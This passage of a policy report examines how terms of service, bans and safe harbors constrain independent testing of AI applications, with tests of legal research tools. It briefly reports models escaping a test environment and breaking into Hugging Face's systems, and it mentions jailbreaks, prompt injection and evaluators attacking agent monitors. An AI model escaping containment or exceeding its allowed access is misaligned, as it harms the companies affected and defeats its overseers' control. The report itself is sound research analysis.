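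New York's attorney general challenged one such ban in *New York v. Network Associates* (2003). Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, told customers not to publish benchmark results or reviews without its consent. It had cited this rule in demanding that a magazine retract an unfavorable review of its firewall. A state court found the wording deceptive and ordered the company to stop using it. One reason was that the notice listed the ban among "rules and regulations", which could make customers think it came from the government. The court did not decide that a more honestly worded ban would be void.

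A broader federal law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, voids terms in standard, non-negotiable contracts that stop an individual from publishing a review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of a company's products, or that penalize them for doing so. The failure rate in the example study looks like a performance assessment, so a term in the companion app's contract that barred the researcher from publishing it would probably be void. The FTC and state attorneys general can also take action against companies that use such terms.

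The act has several limits that matter to testers:

- It protects the review but not necessarily the work behind it. Cohere's terms forbid accessing its service for benchmarking, which is a ban on running the test. A researcher could argue that nobody can assess an app without testing it, but a court may think that this stretches the statute.
- It covers individuals. A university or testing company that signs the contract itself may get no protection.
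- It applies to contracts that a company uses in selling or leasing goods or services, so the maker of a free app might argue that its terms fall outside the act.
- It leaves companies free to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Publishing a leaked system prompt is therefore riskier than publishing a failure rate.

None of these limits excuses the false ages or the script under the contract. A researcher could have a clear right to publish the results and still owe damages for how they obtained them.

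### What the example study could cost the researcher

The direct cost of the example study to the developer is small. If each of the 500 conversations has 20 turns, and the app sends the model an average of 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) per turn and gets 200 back, the study uses 30 million tokens in and 2 million out. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, the developer would pay its provider $90 + $30 = $120.

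The company would therefore look for other losses. The table applies the distinction between testing and publication to the losses the company is most likely to claim.

| Loss the company might claim | Cause | Could it recover the money? |
|---|---|---|
| About $120 in model fees | Testing | Probably, but the suit would cost far more |
| Staff time spent investigating the 20 accounts | Testing | Uncertain; Breyer rejected a similar claim over small-scale scraping |
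| A stronger age check | Testing | Uncertain; the Planned Parenthood ruling helps the company |
| Sales lost because the provider detects the prompts and suspends the app | Testing | Possibly, if the researcher should have foreseen it |
| Sales lost because users read the paper | Publication | Unlikely if the paper is accurate |
| Sales lost because the provider reads the paper and drops the app | Publication | Unlikely if the paper is accurate |

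The most serious risk is a suspension during the test. If the provider detects hundreds of messages about self-harm and cuts off the app for a week, the developer loses a week's revenue before any results are published. A researcher who had read the provider's terms would struggle to argue that this loss was unforeseeable. They could argue instead that the provider chose to punish the developer, or that a safe app should be able to handle messages from distressed users. The second argument is much stronger if the test used ordinary messages rather than jailbreaks.

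The researcher is in a better position if the provider acts only after reading the results. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after a consumer group tested the company's teddy bear. If FoloToy had sued the group for lost sales, it would have been seeking damages for OpenAI's reaction to the group's report. Breyer's order treats such losses as harm from speech, and a company can recover them only by winning a defamation case.

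A court might also order the researcher to stop using the app, particularly if they had kept opening accounts after a ban. It would be far less willing to stop them from publishing results they already had, because the First Amendment makes an order blocking publication very hard to get. The company would therefore gain the most by acting while the test was still running, and closing the accounts then would be quicker and cheaper than going to court.

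## What happens to testers in practice?

AI companies have mostly dealt with unwelcome testers by closing their accounts. Researchers have reported suspensions at four developers, but as of 2025 no AI model maker had sued anyone to enforce its terms. It is much harder to say how many tests the terms have prevented. Surveys suggest that legal risk changes the work of many security researchers, but there is little comparable evidence about people who test AI.

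### Suspensions at four developers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes what testers had run into by March 2024. Its 23 authors, many of whom had red-teamed AI systems themselves, compared the published policies of seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere) and added their own and their colleagues' experiences, gathered in informal discussions.

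They knew of public interest researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or which prompts led to them. They also said that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

Other effects were less visible. Many researchers waited for someone else to publish first and then used similar methods. Some chose milder attacks, such as ones on text rather than images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Several of these habits could also come from ordinary caution about publishing dangerous material. The team admitted that its sample was skewed because it heard only from people who chose to do safety research.

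The policies offered suspended researchers little explanation or recourse. OpenAI and Anthropic explained in some detail how they enforced their rules, Google and Inflection gave users some reason for a penalty, and OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. No company did all three, and Meta and Cohere did none of them. This mattered less at Meta because researchers could download its Llama 2 model and run it themselves.

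All of this describes the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. OpenAI had already widened its promises to researchers after reading a draft of the paper. But Davidson and colleagues found that red teaming was still prohibited in November 2025.

### The Midjourney bans

The best-documented suspensions are those of Reid Southen, an artist who tested whether Midjourney would copy images from films. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which Marcus and Southen published in January 2024, reports that Midjourney produced recognizable actors and characters from films, television and video games.

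Southen's co-author Marcus says Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history before the day was over. Longpre and colleagues say it suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Southen co-wrote their paper, so the two reports aren't independent. Midjourney gave no refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

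Marcus took the ban as a sign of Midjourney's guilt. The evidence doesn't establish that, since a company might also routinely ban someone for requesting images that its rules forbid. Midjourney's terms did warn anyone whose knowing copyright infringement cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

### How a ban works

Model providers use automated systems to detect misuse, and human reviewers check some of what the systems flag. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account if it repeatedly sends suspicious requests. If the requests continue, the developer warns the user and then bans the account.

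The same hypothetical developer has a red team that may send the model any input. An outsider who sent identical prompts would look like an attacker, because a detection system can't determine from the text why someone typed it. Suppose one in every hundred people who send a certain jailbreak is a researcher. A company that bans all hundred has stopped 99 people it wanted to stop, and it has little reason to spend money on identifying the researcher.

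The example study uses ordinary messages that mention self-harm. A companion app can't sensibly ban everyone who sends such messages, since many of these people need help. But 25 such conversations on one account, sent at the speed of a script, could still look like abuse or automation.

A company can also ban a user without going to court. It doesn't have to prove a breach or a loss, and a user who thinks the ban is wrong has to sue. Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin, did so in 2023. Silicon UK's *Study* reported that he was suing X for terminating his account after he published research on far-right influence on the platform.

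Suspensions can spoil a study even if the researcher accepts them. Suppose the companion app closes each of the 20 accounts after five conversations. The researcher then has 100 conversations instead of 500, and if 5% of them are failures, the 95% confidence interval widens from 3.4%–7.3% to about 2.2%–11.2%. If the researcher had planned to run mild scripts before explicit ones, the explicit conversations would be missing, and the app would look safer than it is.

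### Who gets suspended when the product is a wrapper?

Either the tester or the wrapper developer can lose access. The developer can close the tester's account in the app. The provider receives the prompts under the developer's API key and may not know which user wrote them, so its simplest response is to act against the developer.

The providers' contracts allow them to penalize both testers and developers. In the case of the Kumma bear, the provider penalized the developer, FoloToy. It is not known how often a tester's prompts alone have led a provider to cut off a developer's access.

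The possibility matters even if it is rare. A developer that depends on one provider has good reason to ban a suspicious user before the provider notices.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API in July 2025. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which summarized reporting by WIRED. The tests reportedly included coding, creative writing and prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

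OpenAI told WIRED that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, and pointed to its ban on building competing products. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes Anthropic as saying that OpenAI would keep access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

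Abraham and Bucknall cite the case to show that companies can use bans on competing products against benchmarking. The case is weak evidence of a threat to academic testers, because Anthropic objected to a rival's product development and said that benchmarking could continue. But Anthropic itself decided what counted as product development and what counted as benchmarking, which might worry a laboratory that both studies and builds models.

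### Do the terms deter research?

Most of the numbers come from security researchers, who look for flaws that attackers could exploit. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues published a survey of them in 2017, *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. Doe and Whittaker surveyed security researchers and journalists for *Under Pressure* (2026). In September 2023, two months after X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a third survey asked social media researchers about X. Dang reported the results for Reuters.

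| Survey | Who answered | Had received legal threats | Feared legal action | Effect on their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 security researchers | 22% | 49% | About 26% dropped or changed a project out of fear |
| Doe and Whittaker | 90 security researchers and 22 journalists | About half | – | 44% said fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected it |
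| Survey reported by Dang and Silicon UK | 167 platform researchers | – | A majority feared that X would sue | More than 100 studies of X canceled, suspended or changed |

In the 2017 survey, some of the effects lasted for years. One researcher "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another destroyed their notes. But only 8% of the 1,369 people invited completed the survey, and those who had a story about lawyers may have been more likely to answer. Doe and Whittaker recruited through their own websites and social media, so their sample may be skewed in the same way.

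The survey attributed the disrupted studies of X to limits on access, and X had ended free academic use of its main data tool that year. The disruptions are therefore weaker evidence of a fear of lawsuits than they seem. The survey's explanation fits the Copyright Office's finding that companies' control over closed services was the main obstacle to AI research.

Interviews give a clearer account of how the terms deter people. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with 36 researchers about 130 projects and incidents, and with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that the researchers named contract law as a source of risk far more often than any other area of law. Some abandoned projects, and others kept quiet about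 the flaws they had found. *Above the Parapets*, a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io, quotes one who said, "I just bowed and pulled the talk". Everyone in the study had already experienced legal risk, so it can't show how common deterrence is.

Contracts may have become a larger part of testers' legal concerns. *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (Schneier, 2018) describes earlier interviews with 20 security researchers that singled out the CFAA as a legal concern. Since then, *Van Buren* has narrowed the CFAA, while companies can still make their terms of service as broad as they like. The samples are too small to establish a trend.

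The direct evidence for AI is a handful of examples. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) says that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work and told some to redact their findings. Terms of service also kept commercial models out of *RAG-Safety-Bench*, although its paper reports no threats against the team.

### The case that deterrence is small

Many researchers keep testing anyway. Longpre and colleagues list about 20 papers on attacking AI systems, including work on jailbreaks in less common languages and on fine-tuning that removes safety training. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 63% of those who received a legal threat didn't retract or change their work. Only two of the 110 researchers in the 2017 survey had ever been defendants in court over their research.

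*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) observes that many academics ignore legal risk or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. Terms of service can't deter researchers who never consider them, though a ban may still surprise those researchers.

Lawsuits over AI testing also seem to be rare. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of Longpre's co-authors point out that OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking because of how the newspaper had investigated its model. But OpenAI made that accusation while defending itself in a copyright case that the newspaper had started.

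The number of published papers doesn't show how much research the terms prevent, because nobody records how many studies researchers planned. If 40 studies appear in a year, researchers may have planned 40, or planned 80 and given up on half. Even researchers who gave up may be unsure why, because a project can look too slow, too expensive and legally risky at once. In the 2017 survey, about a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a product.

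The published work also favors systems that are easy to test. Longpre and colleagues found that red teaming concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Llama. Researchers can run Llama without an account that anyone could close, but they cannot do this with a companion app. There could therefore be many papers on jailbreaking models and still very little testing of applications.

The terms clearly deter some research, though the evidence doesn't support an estimate of what percentage. They probably do more to steer testers toward certain systems than to stop them from testing altogether.

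### Testers without legal support

Legal risk is greatest for testers with nobody to defend them. A company's consent removes most of that risk, but independent researchers have trouble getting it. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had two academics and two independent researchers ask makers of consumer technology for permission to test their products' security. The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, usually with conditions, while the independent researchers got it from 2 of 20. Most companies never answered the independent researchers.

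Even asking can feel risky. Three other researchers agreed to take part in that experiment but withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies they dealt with.

A university post protects testers less than one might expect. One of Park and Thomas' interviewees said of university lawyers, "They are not there to protect the researcher", and interviewees' experiences with such lawyers were more often bad than good. People who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt safer in industry. Hiring one's own lawyer can work well, since a lawyer's letter is sometimes enough to make a company drop its threat. Some of Doe and Whittaker's respondents withdrew their work because they had neither a lawyer nor an employer to support them. But self-employed researchers in that survey were about as likely as employed ones to consult a lawyer after a threat.

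Students have less money than established researchers and less time to recover from a legal threat or a ban. One interviewee who received legal threats over graduate research was too frightened to eat and lost weight. Even without a legal threat, a doctoral student whose thesis depends on testing one app may have to start again if the company closes their account, while an established laboratory can move its staff to another project.

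## Do researcher access programs and safe harbors cover applications?

Researcher access programs and safe harbors mostly don't cover applications. OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers free use of their models, and they and Google pay for reports of certain flaws, but each company's offers cover only its own models and products. The closest thing to general permission to test an app is a standard statement that HackerOne published in January 2026. A wrapper developer can adopt it, but it doesn't bind the company that supplies the model.

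HackerOne's statement is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue or report researchers who test in good faith. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts. AI companies usually close testers' accounts rather than sue, so a technical safe harbor would often help testers more.

### Free credits

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits to people at universities, research organizations and nonprofits. OpenAI invites proposals on misuse and red teaming, but tells applicants that they are "still bound to our Usage Policies". OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that researchers who think their work got them banned should appeal through the help center.

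Anthropic offers the same sum to researchers who work on AI safety and alignment, but the credits don't work in the Claude app. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, red teamers get no exemption from the usage policy, and the company takes action when an organization's prompts break it too often. A researcher who already collaborates closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, and if Anthropic approves, it labels the account. This works much like a technical safe harbor, but it is available only to researchers who have such a contact.

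At the prices assumed earlier, the example study's 500 conversations would cost about $120, so $1,000 in credits would pay for more than 4,000. If none of those failed, the researcher could rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. But the conversations would be with GPT or Claude through the API, without the companion app's system prompt, filters or age check. In a study of the app itself, the credits are mainly useful for running the model that plays the user.

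In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues argued in *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation* that researcher access programs are an inadequate substitute for independent access. They thought the programs had too little money, represented too few communities and weren't independent of the companies' interests, and they said some never replied to applicants. Anthropic substantially revised its program in July 2024, and OpenAI reopened its own, with changes, in February 2025.

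Some of the criticism still applies. Anthropic sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to applicants it turns down. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and issues credits four to six weeks later, so a researcher who applies in April may not get them until July or August. More importantly, a company that chooses which projects to support can pass over the ones likely to embarrass it.

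OpenAI also has a newer program that gives academics free use of ChatGPT itself. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes it as support for scientific work, which is different from permission to test the product.

### Bounties for safety flaws

Some bug bounties now pay for safety flaws as well as security flaws, but usually not the kind the example study looks for.

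Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the question. Participants must apply, and Anthropic gives those it accepts a free version of its latest model to attack. It wants jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats, and it supplies the questions. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed.

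This does waive the ban on jailbreaking, but only narrowly. A participant couldn't use it to study how Claude answers a teenager who talks about self-harm, let alone how a companion app does.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that aren't security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent. It also pays for reports of ways to evade OpenAI's automation controls and account bans, though evading them would get an ordinary tester into trouble. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI may still reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, so a missing crisis message in ChatGPT might qualify.

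OpenAI's permission under the same program does not override third parties' terms of service. OpenAI tells testers studying the risks of MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third parties involved.

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems. SecurityWeek reported that Google told researchers it didn't think a reward program was the right format for content problems, but encouraged them to report such problems anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists data theft, model theft and "rogue actions" among the flaws that do qualify.

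Anthropic also has a legal safe harbor for conventional security research, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes red teaming of its models, "content issues with model prompts and responses", and any system that a third party owns. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. As written, OpenAI's safe harbor is broader. Longpre and colleagues note that the company extended it to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that few companies actively protected outside research.

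The table compares the programs. A dash marks a point that is unclear.

| Program | Who may apply | What they get | What it waives | Who controls publication | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | People at universities, research organizations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in API credits for a year | Nothing | The researcher, under OpenAI's sharing and publication policy | OpenAI's public models |
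| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment researchers | $1,000 in API credits, occasionally more | Nothing | – | Claude through the API, not the Claude app |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone, but Anthropic selects | Up to $35,000 and a free model to attack | The ban on jailbreaking, within the program | Anthropic | Claude's safeguards on biological threats |
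| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Up to $7,500 | – | – | OpenAI's products, without jailbreaks |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | – | Up to $30,000 | – | – | Google's AI products, without jailbreaks or prompt injection |
| Anthropic Responsible Disclosure Policy | Anyone | A promise not to sue | Legal action over good-faith security research | The researcher, after notice from Anthropic | Anthropic's websites and apps, but not what its models write |

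Scope aside, bounties fit the example study badly because they reward flaws that staff can reproduce and then fix. OpenAI, for example, requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time. A companion app that encourages self-harm in 5% of conversations could do a great deal of harm, but it would fall far short of a threshold like that.

### What do wrapper developers offer?

The earlier table of terms contains no wrapper products. The best evidence on wrapper developers comes from *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists as AI vendors. These include model providers, makers of AI applications and data science platforms.

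Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Makers of generative AI applications often had policies that didn't mention AI. Such a company may still accept a report, but testers can't know this in advance. For example, the coding tool Cursor had a policy that didn't mention AI, yet its maker fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

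The policies that mentioned AI favored security research over safety research. Unauthorized access to data was in scope in all nine that mentioned it. Jailbreaking was in scope in only 3 of the 11 that mentioned it, and harmful or insecure output was in scope in 10 of 22. Tripadvisor excluded all attacks on its AI systems, while Skyscanner gave testers a sample query for checking its AI for bias. About two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the rest.

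These figures probably make wrapper developers look better than they are. Piao and colleagues left out the many smaller companies that add a ready-made model to a simple product, a group that could easily include the developer of a companion app. Their preliminary look at such companies suggested that few had AI disclosure policies.

### HackerOne's safe harbor, line by line

HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. A company that runs a program on HackerOne's platform can adopt the text as its own, so "us" in the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* means the adopting company.

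The statement calls good-faith AI research "authorized activity", which helps researchers because the CFAA punishes access without authorization. The protection covers research on AI systems that the company owns or controls, if the researcher reports it to the company while the program is running. A researcher who publishes a failure rate without reporting it to the company may therefore lose the protection.

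Three promises follow:

- **Waiver of terms.** The company exempts the research from any part of its terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with it, "on a limited basis". In the example study, this would lift the bans on scripts, extra accounts, false ages and forbidden content. The statement doesn't explain what "limited" means.
- **No legal action.** The company won't sue the researcher or report them, even for "bypassing technological measures". As far as this company is concerned, that removes the worry about Section 1201. The statement doesn't specify who the company won't report them to. It presumably means the authorities, but a researcher could argue that it also covers giving their name to the model provider.
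- **Support against others.** If someone else takes legal action, the company will make known, on request, that the research was in good faith. The researcher still has to pay for a lawyer.

The definition of good faith covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The research must aim to avoid harm, and the results must serve mainly to make the system or its users safer. This closes the gap that HackerOne pointed out in the Justice Department's policy, because an unintended outcome can occur without hacking, as when a companion app describes a method of self-harm to a teenager.

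The examples of bad faith are withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product. Reverse engineering appears only in the example about competing products, so a researcher who extracts the system prompt to explain a failure seems safe. Publishing the prompt would be riskier, because the company might call it sensitive data.

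The statement includes no promise to keep accounts open. If the app's abuse detection closed all 20 accounts after five conversations each, the researcher could point out that the company had waived the rules they broke, but would still have lost the data. The statement also contains nothing about publication, so any disclosure rules in the company's program would still apply.

Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers, a company shouldn't decide by itself whether research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively. If the companion app's developer sent a letter withdrawing it halfway through the study, the 250 conversations already held would stay protected. Adopting the safe harbor doesn't change what a program covers, so a company that lists only its website and payment system offers no protection to someone who wants to test its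 chatbot.

The final limit matters most for wrapper products. The company says that it is "not able to authorize AI research on third-party AI systems" and that third parties aren't bound.

### If the wrapper developer adopts it and the model provider doesn't

Suppose the companion app runs on Claude, and its developer adopts HackerOne's statement and lists the app as in scope, but Anthropic has authorized nothing.

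The sensible reading is that the app counts as a system the developer owns or controls, since the developer chose the model, wrote the system prompt and runs the age check. This isn't obvious, because the developer rents the model, which is the app's most important part. But every message to the app also goes to Claude, so the researcher can't test the app without also using Claude.

How much the safe harbor helps therefore depends on what the researcher sends. If the simulated user only describes their distress, the researcher has about as much permission as they can get, because Anthropic's policy allows the message and the developer has waived its own rules about scripts, accounts and ages. Jailbreaks and requests for methods of self-harm would still break Anthropic's rules, which the developer can't waive.

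If the researcher sent such messages anyway, Anthropic could suspend the developer, which might then demand its lost revenue from the researcher. A developer that adopts the safe harbor gives up that claim and bears the loss itself. This gives a small company a strong reason not to adopt the safe harbor, or to keep jailbreaks out of its program's scope. The developer could also ask its provider for approval first, though few providers are likely to have a routine way of giving it.

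It is unclear which companies have adopted the statement. HackerOne's announcement names no adopters, and neither does CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The announcement mentions Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor. Adopters can display a badge on their program's page, so a tester can check companies one at a time. Uptake may be slow because new programs get HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research by default, while companies must opt in to the AI one.

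### Evaluators inside the AI companies

A few selected evaluators get far more access than any of these programs offer. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI vets and commissions a network of outside red teamers, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Other evaluators negotiate private contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that their terms are rarely public and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

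Embedded evaluators go further by working inside an AI company, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two trials. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved.

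In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to this. The commitments should let outsiders examine models before release and see how the companies use them internally.

They don't extend to other companies' applications, because Anthropic can give access only to its own offices and systems. The companion app's system prompt, filters and age check belong to the wrapper developer, which hasn't promised access to them. The plans for these assessments also have a different focus. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and whether the models are aligned. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider whether AI facilitates self-harm, but their proposed audits cover the companies that build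 the most capable systems.

An embedded evaluator could in principle study how a provider polices the apps on its API, for instance by asking what OpenAI knew about the Kumma bear before a consumer group tested it. Neither trial covered questions like this.

A good result for a model also wouldn't establish much about the apps built on it. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding from one setting shouldn't automatically transfer to another, because the risk changes with the configuration and the users. They object that independent verification is developing around the biggest AI developers and catastrophic risks, with little attention to products that other companies build. They also report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the embedded evaluators'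 independence.

### Does European law give researchers access?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data from these services to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to users' mental well-being. Article 40(12) gives other researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is public on the service's interface.

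On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service among the 28 designated so far.

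The designation may not cover the many ChatGPT conversations that involve no search. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers users' queries, including by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They suggest that the chat function could already count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

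If they are right, a vetted researcher might obtain data that no outside test can produce. For example, OpenAI's records might show how often real users get a harmful answer about self-harm, which a researcher can't learn from five hundred scripted conversations. If they are wrong, researchers may get data only about search.

Even then, a right to data wouldn't give researchers permission to run tests. Article 40(12) covers public data, and a reply that ChatGPT writes for one user probably isn't public. A researcher who wanted to open accounts with false ages would still need OpenAI's consent.

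Article 40 already covers one AI application, Google's AI Overviews, which adds AI-written summaries to search results. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using the article to investigate whether these summaries take readers away from news sites. AI Overviews isn't a wrapper product, because Google makes the model itself.

Snapchat's My AI is a closer case because it launched on OpenAI's technology and is offered inside a designated service. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. Researchers could argue that My AI is a related system of the social network, but Snap could answer that people use it by sending it private messages.

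Most companion apps are much too small for Article 40 to apply. Even a very popular one might not be covered, because the article applies only to platforms and search engines. Reddit and Roblox qualified as platforms because their users share content publicly, whereas conversations in a companion app are private.

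## Which applications have outsiders tested, and what did they find?

Outsiders have tested legal research tools and companion and therapy chatbots in some depth, and both kinds of application did badly. In 2024, three legal tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of one team's questions. In 2025, companion apps responded appropriately to a simulated teenager's health crisis in 10 of 45 conversations. Outsiders have published few tests of other kinds of application.

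Most testers accessed the apps as ordinary customers. They rarely tested the underlying model separately, so their results usually show how often an app failed but not whether the failures came from the model or from what the app added to it.

### Legal research tools

By 2024, several lawyers had got into trouble for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Legal publishers were selling AI tools on the promise that theirs were different. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". (A hallucination is something a model makes up.)

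Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three such tools. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that nobody could accuse them of choosing ones the tools got wrong. The tools were Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products: Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on the company's how-to guides for lawyers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searches court decisions and statutes. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, which makes it the clearest wrapper product in any of these tests.

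The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in nearly half of its complete answers. It looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it left most questions unanswered.

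The gap between Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool is probably real. With 202 questions, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for the Westlaw tool. Length may explain part of the gap, since the Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake.

Many of the mistakes would be easy to miss. The Westlaw tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided while citing the real case, so a lawyer would have to read the case to notice. Errors like this don't break LexisNexis' promise if "hallucination-free" means only that the link leads to a real document. When the team asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case.

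The team also put the questions to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, without giving it any documents to search. It hallucinated more often than the legal tools, which suggests that looking up documents helped. But the team had also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it more likely to guess.

### Thomson Reuters says no, then yes

The first version of the study left out the Westlaw tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company was selling the tool to law firms but not offering it for research. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the study, said in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the refusal "illustrates a core point of the study".

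Thomson Reuters objected that the team should have tested AI-Assisted Research instead of Ask Practical Law AI. A spokesperson quoted in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* called AI-Assisted Research "the right tool for this work" and said the company had now made it available. The objection was fair, since Ask Practical Law AI was never meant to cover all of the law. But within weeks, LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that AI-Assisted Research had done worse.

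LexisNexis' terms forbid scripted access, so Magesh and colleagues pasted in every question by hand. They attribute their small sample to restricted access and the labor of grading each answer. They add that newer tools such as Harvey were even harder to access.

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the tests and softened its language a little, saying that "our promise is not perfection" while still calling the linked citations hallucination-free. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), came out a year later with the same results from spring 2024. As LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out, the study doesn't cover either company's newer product, LexisNexis' Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. The 33% figure therefore can't be taken as a fact about what lawyers use today.

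### Therapy bots and simulated teenagers

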